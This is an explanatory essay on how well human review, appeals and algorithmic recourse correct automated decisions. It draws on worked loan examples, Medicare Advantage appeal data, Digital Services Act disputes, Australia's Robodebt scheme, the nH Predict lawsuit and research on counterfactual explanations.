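Tests that give people deliberately or predictably wrong advice measure automation bias more directly. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. Article 14 calls for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but subject expertise evidently isn't enough to resist it.

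Adding an explanation can make people's decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment, which the EDPS also describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. This is a particular concern with language models. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, a reviewer who carefully read the models' reasoning would have found nothing to object to.

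In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in hiring and lending. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't, and others saw none. According to the EDPS, the participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Trusting machines too much explains only part of this, because a clerk who shares the bank's priorities may look closely at a biased recommendation and see no mistake in it.

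### When review adds mistakes

Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Clerks then review every decision. They catch 30 percent of the wrong ones, but also overturn 2 percent of the right ones:

- Of the 50 wrong decisions, the clerks correct 15 and miss 35.
- Of the 950 right decisions, they overturn 19.

After the review, 35 + 19 = 54 decisions are wrong, which is 4 more than if the clerks had done nothing. Although they leave 98 percent of the right decisions alone, they add more errors than they correct because there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one. They reduce the total only if the percentage of wrong decisions they catch is more than 19 times the percentage of right decisions they overturn. If they still overturn 2 percent of the right ones, they need to catch more than 38 percent of the wrong ones. If they still catch 30 percent of the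 wrong ones, they can overturn at most about 1.6 percent of the right ones.

The table shows what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. The figures are rounded.

| Change | Errors before review | Wrong decisions left | Right decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| Clerks catch 50 percent of the wrong decisions | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
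| Clerks overturn only 1 percent of the right decisions | 50 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| The software makes 100 mistakes | 100 | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Clerks review only 200 borderline decisions, which contain 40 of the mistakes | 50 | 38 | 3 | 41 |

The same clerks improve the results of bad software but worsen those of better software, which fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. Reviewing only borderline decisions works best among the changes that keep the original software, even though the clerks are no more skilful. But it can miss some of the worst mistakes. For example, an applicant whose file contains somebody else's large debt may score so far below the threshold that no clerk sees the case.

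Bad review is hard to recognise from outside. In the first row of the table, the clerks change 34 decisions and so agree with the software 96.6 percent of the time, while a perfect reviewer would agree 95 percent of the time. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That could mean the officers barely looked or the system was usually right. To find out, an auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong.

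The total also counts all errors equally, although they affect different people. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals. The review then leads to loans for 15 people who can repay them and 19 who probably can't. The bank pays for most of the 19 new mistakes, although those borrowers may end up in serious debt. An applicant whom the software wrongly refused would reasonably want the review to continue, even if it raises the total number of errors.

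### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green draws a broader conclusion from this kind of evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws in them. The policies expect people to do checks that the evidence suggests they can't do well. They also make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can defend an unreliable or secret algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, then blame that official if the algorithm harms someone.

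In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a risk score from a private company that kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such scores as long as they didn't determine the sentence and judges received written warnings about the scores' limits. The judge's discretion thus became a reason to allow a score that the defendant couldn't examine. Experiments on automation bias give little reason to think that a written warning makes up for the defendant's inability to examine the score.

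Madeleine Elish calls officials and operators who take the blame for a system's failures "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. The refusal from the fictional bank has the clerk's name on it, even though the clerk didn't choose the model, set the threshold or decide how many files to review in a day.

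Governments still rely heavily on human review. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping "a human in the loop" is becoming the default answer in American policy on public-sector AI. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human to make a system look good without showing what that person does. They recommend asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

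Green's first criticism is better supported than his second. To prove that oversight rules help bad systems spread, one would have to know what agencies would have done without the rules, and some would surely have bought the same software and employed no reviewers. Green isn't proposing to remove reviewers, which would leave applicants with nobody who could consider facts missing from the file. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits its purpose and that people can oversee it as planned. He also wants the public to be able to review this evidence.

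The EDPS agrees with much of this. It supports public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use, and says that governments should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. Reviewers can miss faults that don't show up in single cases. If a model gives everyone in one district a slightly lower score, a clerk who sees one file at a time may find each refusal reasonable. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern. Private banks don't put new software to a public vote, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

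### How to make review more effective

The EDPS still thinks organisations can improve review and adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a technical way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job. A clerk who can see the pay slips but whose bonus depends on processing 100 files a day meets only some of these conditions.

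Time is the easiest of these resources to calculate. If a clerk spends 10 minutes on each file and works 7 hours a day, reviewing 1,000 decisions takes about 24 working days, while reviewing 200 borderline ones takes about 5. The bank would have to exclude this time from speed targets. Otherwise, clerks who take 10 minutes will look slower than colleagues who take one.

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage this, and that it can reduce automation bias. But automation then saves much less time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task first. The extra time may be worthwhile for a mortgage, but a lender is unlikely to spend it on every small loan.

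A second reviewer helps only under some rules for overturning decisions. Suppose two clerks independently review the 1,000 decisions, with the same success rates as before. If either clerk can overturn a decision alone, they catch 51 percent of the wrong ones but also overturn almost 4 percent of the right ones, leaving about 62 errors. If both must agree to overturn a decision, they catch only 9 percent of the wrong ones but overturn almost none of the right ones, leaving about 46 errors. In practice, two clerks with the same training will often make the same mistakes, so a second reviewer would change these totals less. The clerks also need to work separately, because someone who sees a colleague's decision first may just confirm it.

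Airport security uses seeded test cases to keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. As the EDPS explains, a program called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed them. A bank could similarly mix files with planted errors into its clerks' work. If a clerk catches 12 out of 40, the bank knows the catch rate is about 30 percent. It should also include files that senior staff have thoroughly checked and found correct, to measure how often clerks overturn right decisions. Seeding works less well for unexpected problems, since the bank can only plant the kinds of errors it has thought of.

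None of this helps if clerks are afraid to use their authority. One remedy is to judge their overrides as a group. Some borrowers will default whoever approves them, so a single default doesn't show that a clerk was wrong to depart from the score. The bank could check whether all the loans that clerks approved after the software recommended refusal are, as a group, repaid about as reliably as the loans the software approved. If they are, the clerks have found good borrowers whom the software would have refused, and the bank has a reason to let clerks keep overriding it.

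## How a decision is contested, and how often contests succeed

If no clerk catches a mistake before the bank sends the refusal, the applicant has to point it out. Contesting a decision means challenging it and demanding that the organisation reconsider it. The bank then has to answer what the applicant says, whereas a clerk can check a file without hearing from anyone.

### From filing to remedy

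Take again the loan applicant who owes only 5,000 euros and should have passed with a score of 8.5. The bank's file shows 15,000 because it still includes a loan the applicant has repaid. Under the GDPR, a contest would go roughly like this:

1. The applicant writes to the bank and explains what is wrong with the decision. Article 22 sets no form or deadline for this.
2. The applicant adds evidence, such as a letter from the old lender. The GDPR makes the bank responsible for the accuracy of its data, but in practice the bank has no reason to doubt its figure until the applicant supplies a better one.
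3. An employee with the authority to change the decision reconsiders it. The bank has as long to reply as it does for an access request, normally a month.
4. If the employee agrees, the bank corrects the debt and decides again. If the bank rejects the request, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

A loan refusal stands while the applicant contests it. People who dispute the accuracy of their data can demand that a company restrict its use of the data while it checks, but this doesn't get them the loan. Putting a decision on hold helps most when the decision takes something away, such as by closing an account, stopping a benefit or claiming a debt.

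In 2021 the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compared the GDPR's right to contest with three other systems. The models of contestation they describe differ in how precisely the law prescribes the procedure and whether it sets the criteria for a successful challenge.

| System | What the person has to show | Time limits | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
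| GDPR, Article 22 | The law lists no grounds | A month for the reply, with extensions | The deployer, then an authority or court | The decision stands |
| US law on credit card bills | One of several listed billing errors | 60 days to write; at most 90 days for the company to resolve it | The card company | The customer can withhold the disputed amount |
| US law on online copyright complaints | A sworn statement that the host removed the material by mistake | The host restores it after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues | A court, if the owner sues | The material stays offline |
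| EU "right to be forgotten" | That privacy outweighs the public's interest in a search result | A month for the reply, with extensions | The search engine, then an authority or court | The result stays up |

The credit card system is the easiest for an ordinary person to use. Customers keep their money during the dispute, so the company has a reason to hurry, and most of the listed errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived, are simple to describe. A loan applicant who thinks a model gives debt too much weight has no such list. Few people contest copyright removals, even though the rules for doing so are exact, and one likely reason is that they have to give their name and accept that the owner may sue them.

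Kaminski and Urban favour a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They note that American proposals have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments, which check the system as a whole but don't give individuals a chance to be heard.

### What a person needs in order to contest

In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, the legal scholar Bayamlioğlu treats contesting as the core remedy in Article 22 and works out how much people need to know to contest a decision. In a 2018 article, he had already listed four things they need to know: the data used, the rules the system applied, the decision's context and further consequences, and who is accountable for it.

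Information about the data, the rule, the consequences and who is accountable each helps an applicant contest a decision in a different way. An applicant who sees the data can say that the debt isn't theirs. One who knows the rule can argue that three points for every 10,000 euros is too many. Applicants who know the consequences, such as the same score also affecting a phone contract, can judge whether a dispute is worth the trouble. Without knowing who is accountable, an applicant may spend months writing to a credit agency about a threshold that the bank set.

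Bayamlioğlu's first layer of transparency is information that people can read and understand, such as the reply to an access request. He thinks this layer is limited because some systems are too complex to explain and companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of them secret. His second layer consists of measures that don't depend on the individual's understanding, including interpretable designs, institutional oversight and technical scrutiny of the algorithm. In the loan example, an authority could test whether the weight given to debt has any basis in the repayment records, and the applicant could use its finding to contest the decision.

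Other researchers want designers to plan for disputes from the beginning. Marco Almada argued in 2019 that a right to human intervention achieves little if developers add it to a finished system, because the person who intervenes may have no way to see or change what the software did. In 2022 Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the literature on such "contestable AI" and drew from it five features that a system should have:

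- safeguards against harmful behaviour
- controls that let people influence a decision while the system is making it
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the system

They added six practices for developers, including outside oversight and quality checks after launch. The fictional bank could show applicants the three figures before it calculates the score, with a button beside each one to report a mistake. The applicant would then correct the debt in a minute without having to appeal. Most of these ideas are still untested. Alfrink's team later showed civil servants in Amsterdam a concept for contestable camera cars, and the civil servants' doubts were largely about whether the city would have the capacity to respond to objections.

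### How few mistakes an appeal reaches

People drop out at each step on the way to a successful appeal. Suppose an organisation wrongly refuses 1,000 people, with invented but plausible rates for each step. If 60 percent receive a notice they can use, 600 know enough to object. If 12 percent of those 600 appeal and 80 percent of the 72 appeals succeed, the organisation corrects about 58 decisions and leaves about 942 mistakes in place.

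| Change | Mistakes corrected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 72 |
| Everyone gets a usable notice | 96 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 115 |

A perfect appeals department would correct decisions about only 14 more people. Getting more people to appeal would correct far more decisions, even if the department stayed as it is.

The best real-world figures come from Medicare Advantage, the plans that private insurers run with public money for older and disabled Americans. Insurers require advance approval for costly treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million requests that insurers refused fully or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals, and insurers changed their decision in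 80.7 percent of the appeals. Overall, insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9 percent of the total. The data don't show which refusals involved software, so the figures describe appeals in general rather than appeals against automated decisions specifically.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers only the largest insurers, reports that 67 percent of appeals against refusals of non-urgent requests succeeded in 2025. The two analyses cover different insurers and requests, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win. The newer figures come from reports that insurers first had to publish in 2026. The rules don't require insurers to state how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports a success rate of 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

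Appeals succeeded less often in two other kinds of American insurance, at 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage differs in that when an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers examine the first appeal more carefully. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the plans also differ in their patients and treatments.

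### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

It is tempting to conclude from a reversal rate of 80 percent that 80 percent of all refusals were wrong. Two imaginary insurers show why this doesn't follow. Each refuses 1,000 requests and receives 100 appeals, of which 80 succeed:

- The first insurer wrongly refused 100 requests. Most of the people concerned appealed.
- The second wrongly refused 800 requests. Only one in ten of the people concerned appealed.

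The two insurers have identical appeal statistics, but one was wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the first insurer's situation is the more natural assumption. But many people with a strong case are too ill to appeal or don't know they can.

Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrongful refusals in 2024 could therefore be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the patients who didn't appeal had a case, to 98 percent, if all of them did. The 2024 figures alone can't narrow that range. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a document missing from the first request. In that case the patient still had to wait, but the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable given the information it had.

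Measuring the error rate requires examining refusals that nobody appealed. The inspector general examined a random sample of refusals from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13 percent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That same year, insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that people appealed. The 13 percent error rate is far below that reversal rate, though it is still serious when insurers refuse millions of requests.

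A very high reversal rate can still be a reason to investigate. The inspector general's newer report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals by 19 insurers, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the refusals appealed. The American Hospital Association gives reversal rates of only 36 percent for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, so insurers don't simply give in to everyone who appeals. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and recommended that the government find out what was going wrong in the first reviews.

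### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms contest decisions in two stages. Under Article 20, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, users can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision, such as one to remove a post or leave up content they reported. The platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body at the platform's expense. The platform's decision normally stands during both stages, and the outside body's ruling isn't binding.

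At the first stage, users appealed 165 million platform decisions in about two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Complaints about content that platforms refuse to remove may do worse. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by the organisation HateAid in which the share of successful internal complaints fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 7.2 percent in 2025. The Commission's figure covers far more cases, but it comes from the platforms and includes mistakes they lost nothing by correcting.

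In October 2025 the European Commission found provisionally that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the second stage. The centre, one of the certified bodies, first checks whether a dispute falls within its scope and then asks the platform for the post or account content. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Otherwise its staff compare the content with the platform's rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible, and took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

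Users won 88 percent of the roughly 10,300 decisions, mostly by default. In 72 percent of all decisions, the platform hadn't sent the content, so the centre ruled for the user without reviewing it. When the centre did review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. People who had lost a whole account fared worst. The centre could review the content in fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

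A ruling may change nothing, even when it gives reasons. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90 percent of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13 percent. Some of the group work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in platforms taking these rulings seriously. But the gap between two companies under the same law is too large to dismiss because of that interest.

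The procedure can work well when the platform cooperates. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred parts of it, as Meta's rules required. The centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015, shows how a government can lose individual contests for years and continue as before. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, because the amount depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only what employers reported, usually a total for the year. The scheme combined the two in four steps:

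1. Software compared the tax office's figure with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the figures differed, the person got a letter asking them to confirm or correct the information online.
3. If they didn't answer, or couldn't prove what they had earned in each fortnight, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period and recalculated their benefits.
4. The difference became a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty on top.

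For example, a woman might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, 26,000 in total, and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Averaging her wages over the year's 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars for each, including those in which she earned nothing.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. She was entitled to the full 500. On an income of 1,000 she would have been entitled to 50, so the software calculates that she received 450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total. With the penalty, she has to pay 6,435 dollars, although she owes nothing. The method is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

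The woman could contest the debt, but the scheme had reversed the burden of proof. The agency had no evidence of what she earned in a given fortnight, so legally it had no debt to collect. In practice, she had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be several years old, from employers that might have closed. Early letters also left out the phone number of the team handling these cases. Until the government changed this in early 2017, people could have to start repaying a debt while they were still disputing it.

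If Centrelink rejected her evidence, she could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. An appeal would have led to a published ruling at a higher level, but decisions at Carney's level weren't published, so other people couldn't learn from them that the method was unlawful. The agency adjusted the debts in those cases but kept averaging other people's income. It had been warned in 2014, when lawyers in the department responsible for benefits policy advised that averaging didn't fit the law.

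Victoria Legal Aid then went to the Federal Court. In its first case, brought for Madeleine Masterton in 2019, the government dropped the debt before the court could rule on the method. The government also dropped Deanna Amato's debt, but her case continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had been unlawful. Days before the court's order, and more than four years after the scheme began, it had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

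The government began refunds in 2020. In June 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, and approved a class action settlement that included 112 million dollars in compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars, subject to the court's approval.

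Reviews and tribunals helped the people who used them, but each successful contest removed only one debt, while the same calculation produced thousands more. The government had little financial reason to correct the method, because it could settle the cases it was likely to lose and keep collecting from people who hadn't complained.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Families of patients in the United States are trying to challenge an insurer's alleged use of a program to deny coverage, rather than individual denials. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued the parent company, UnitedHealth Group. They claim that it used the program, nH Predict, in place of doctors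 to deny coverage. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with past patients.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says that the tool is a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, as quoted in Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

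News reports often give the program a "90 percent error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of denials were reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Even if both figures are right, the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The 0.2 percent is also hard to reconcile with the inspector general's 18 percent appeal rate for skilled nursing. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the program, does have a poor record in skilled nursing. Insurers reversed 97 percent of its refusals that people appealed, according to HHS OIG, but that figure covers naviHealth's decisions in general and doesn't isolate the program's role.

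In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the families' contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The families therefore don't have to prove that every refusal was medically wrong if they can show that software made the decisions instead.

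They have also obtained information that a patient could hardly get alone. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules, because the judge wasn't persuaded that they mattered to a contract claim. In Bayamlioğlu's terms, the families may learn more about who is accountable than about the rules the system applied.

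No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made any of these decisions. The latest dispute is over the families' claim, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they were promised. On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court gave the families until 14 October to name their experts.

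*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but the timetable may slip because the September ruling also told both sides to propose new dates for other steps. Even on the May timetable, a trial would come more than five years after Lokken's injury.

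### The case against wider appeal rights

The cost of correcting a decision depends on who appeals. If an appeal costs a bank 200 euros and 80 percent succeed, each correction costs 250 euros. If the bank encourages everyone to appeal and the success rate drops to 10 percent, each correction costs 2,000 euros. That would be reasonable for a mortgage but far too much for a phone contract at 10 euros a month. Customers, including those who never appeal, eventually pay much of the cost.

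More appeals can also mean longer waits for everyone, or hurried reviews. Pausing decisions during appeals makes this worse, because even people without a case can delay the outcome by filing. A platform that had to keep every suspended account open during an appeal would give fraudsters several more weeks to find victims. This is a reason for exceptions where delay endangers others, but a weak reason not to pause a disputed welfare debt, since the government can still collect the money later if the debt is valid.

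The objection about fairness is harder to answer, because people who write well, have time and know a lawyer are more likely to appeal and to do it properly. In Cook County, Illinois, where officials estimated home values with statistical models, the Chicago Tribune found in 2017 that appeals had made property taxes more unequal, because owners in wealthier areas appealed more often. When a county has to raise a fixed sum, reducing one owner's tax means that others pay more. A bank that corrects a wrongful loan refusal doesn't have to refuse another applicant, but the people who get refusals corrected will still tend to be those who needed help least.

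Making the result of an appeal depend less on the person's skill is better than removing the right to appeal, which would also take it from patients whose doctors appeal for them. Medicare Advantage does this in part by automatically sending rejected appeals to an independent reviewer, though somebody still has to file the first appeal.

Organisations can also use a successful appeal to find other people with the same problem. If the fictional bank learns that its file still includes a loan the applicant has repaid, it can search for other repaid loans from the same lender and reopen the refusals they affected. The search would cost far less than hundreds of separate appeals, and it would reach people who would never have appealed. Centrelink could have done the same after the tribunal's rulings in 2017, because its computers had calculated the debts and could have listed every one based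 on averaged income.

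## What a refused person can do to get a different result

Contesting a refusal helps when the bank has made a mistake. If the bank's figures are right, the applicant with a score of 5.5 can still ask what to change before applying again. Computer scientists use the term "recourse" for the actions a person can take to change a system's decision about them. They treat finding recourse as a search problem. Many changes would raise the score to 8, and the task is to find the one that is easiest for the applicant to make.

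### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to compute counterfactual explanations, the kind that tell people what would have changed the result. In their example, an applicant learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a figure, a computer solves this problem:

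min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's actual data, and x′ is a changed version of it.
- f(x′) is the score the model gives to the changed data.
- y′ is the score the person needs.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two versions, a measure of how much has changed.
- λ is the penalty for missing the needed score. The computer raises it step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

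The loan applicant needs another 2.5 points, and any one of these changes would supply them:

- repaying about 8,333 euros of debt, at 3 points per 10,000 euros
- earning 12,500 euros more a year, at 2 points per 10,000 euros
- waiting two and a half years, at 1 point per year in the job

Finding the smallest change requires comparing euros with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median distance of people's values from the median, so that a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose this typical distance is 10,000 euros for income, 5,000 euros for debt and three years for time in the job. The raise then counts as 1.25, the repayment as 1.67 and the wait as 0.83, so the computer recommends waiting. If other people's debts varied more, with a typical distance of 20,000 euros, the repayment would count as only 0.42 and the computer would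 recommend that instead, even though the applicant's own circumstances were the same.

### Leaving out impossible changes

The smallest change may be one that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limit the search to actions a person can take:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

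- x is again the person's data.
- a is an action, written as a list of changes to those data.
- A(x) is the set of actions that are feasible for this person.
- cost(a; x) is how difficult the action is for this person.
- f here gives the decision itself, +1 for approval and −1 for refusal.

If no action in A(x) leads to approval, the calculation proves that the person has no recourse, provided the bank is right about what people can do. Suppose the bank also deducts 10 points from anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan. With such a record, the applicant would need 12.5 more points. Repaying the whole debt would add 4.5. If the bank assumes that people can earn at most 10,000 euros more and wait at most five years, those changes would add another 2 and 5 points. The total is 11.5, so the applicant has no recourse. If the bank allowed a sixth year, the total would reach 12.5 and the calculation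 would show that the applicant has recourse.

Ordinary technical choices affect recourse too. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that makes a model use fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but some people lost all recourse. For the rest, the median change needed to reverse a refusal rose from 20 to 39 percentiles on the feature that had to move most. A 39-percentile change would take someone from the middle of the population to the 89th percentile. In another experiment, they left borrowers under 35 out of the training data. Young adults then needed a median change of 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. These are calculations from records, and no borrower tried to make these changes.

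### When one change causes another

The loan applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job. Suppose it pays the 12,500 euros more that the bank mentioned in its letter. Starting the job resets the years in the current job to zero, so the score is 2 × 5.25 − 3 × 1.5 + 0 = 6.0, and the bank refuses again. The new job would have to pay 22,500 euros more than the old one for the bank to approve the loan now. With a raise of 12,500 euros, the applicant reaches 8 after two years in the new job, only six months sooner than by staying in the old one.

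Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, include such knock-on effects in the search. They replace x + a with the data a person would have after an action and everything that follows from it. In their example, someone earns 75,000 dollars and has 25,000 in the bank. The lender approves if the salary plus five times the balance reaches 225,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation might recommend saving another 5,000. But suppose people save 30 percent of their salary. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

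1. Find what the savings rule leaves unexplained. Thirty percent of 75,000 is 22,500, so the other 2,500 came from elsewhere.
2. Apply the action, here a raise to 85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance, which becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, enough for the loan. By the paper's measure, this takes about half the effort of saving another 5,000 directly. For 50 refused people in a German credit dataset, following the older kind of advice took on average 39 percent more effort with one type of model and 65 percent more with another.

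These savings depend on knowing what causes what. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review that covers this method, notes that a full causal model is often unavailable and that nobody can guarantee recourse without one. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and people can spot wrong data without them. That is a good defence of using counterfactuals to find errors, but a weaker one of using them as advice. A bank could prevent the most common misunderstanding by adding that changing jobs resets the years.

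### When the bank changes the rule

Suppose the applicant stays in the old job, sells a car and repays the 8,333 euros within six months. The extra half year in the job adds 0.5 points, for a score of 8.5. But the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold to 9, so it refuses the applicant again. With a margin of one point, the advice would have been to repay about 11,667 euros, or 40 percent more.

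Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested whether advice to refused people still works after the model changes. They trained a model on credit, education or criminal justice data and computed what the people it refused would have to change to be approved. They then trained a second model in the same way on newer or otherwise different data and checked whether it would approve people who followed the advice. Changes over time, differences between places and corrections to the data could all make the advice fail, including advice from causal methods.

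They also proved that, under their assumptions, advice that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail, because it takes people only just past the threshold. For a simple linear model, the share of advice that fails when the threshold rises by δ is 1 − e^(−ρδ), where 1/ρ is the average margin by which the advice clears the old threshold. If the threshold rises by one point, 63 percent of the advice fails when the average margin is one point, and 39 percent fails when it is two points.

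Several methods look for changes that would still work under somewhat different models. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced an early one, ROAR. When *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the 2021 tests, only 36 of 72 results came within 15 percent of the originals. The success rates mostly matched, but one of the measures of the effort required often didn't.

Advice designed to stay valid after a model is retrained can still fail. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) reports 7,020 tests of three methods for producing such advice on 39 datasets. The share of advice that survived retraining ranged from almost none to almost all, so there is no general failure rate to give an applicant. Longer-lasting advice also tended to push people towards the typical profile of those already approved, and it was associated with larger differences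 between demographic groups in the effort needed to follow it. These are correlations, but a plausible explanation is that a model has the most evidence about the kinds of people most common in its training data.

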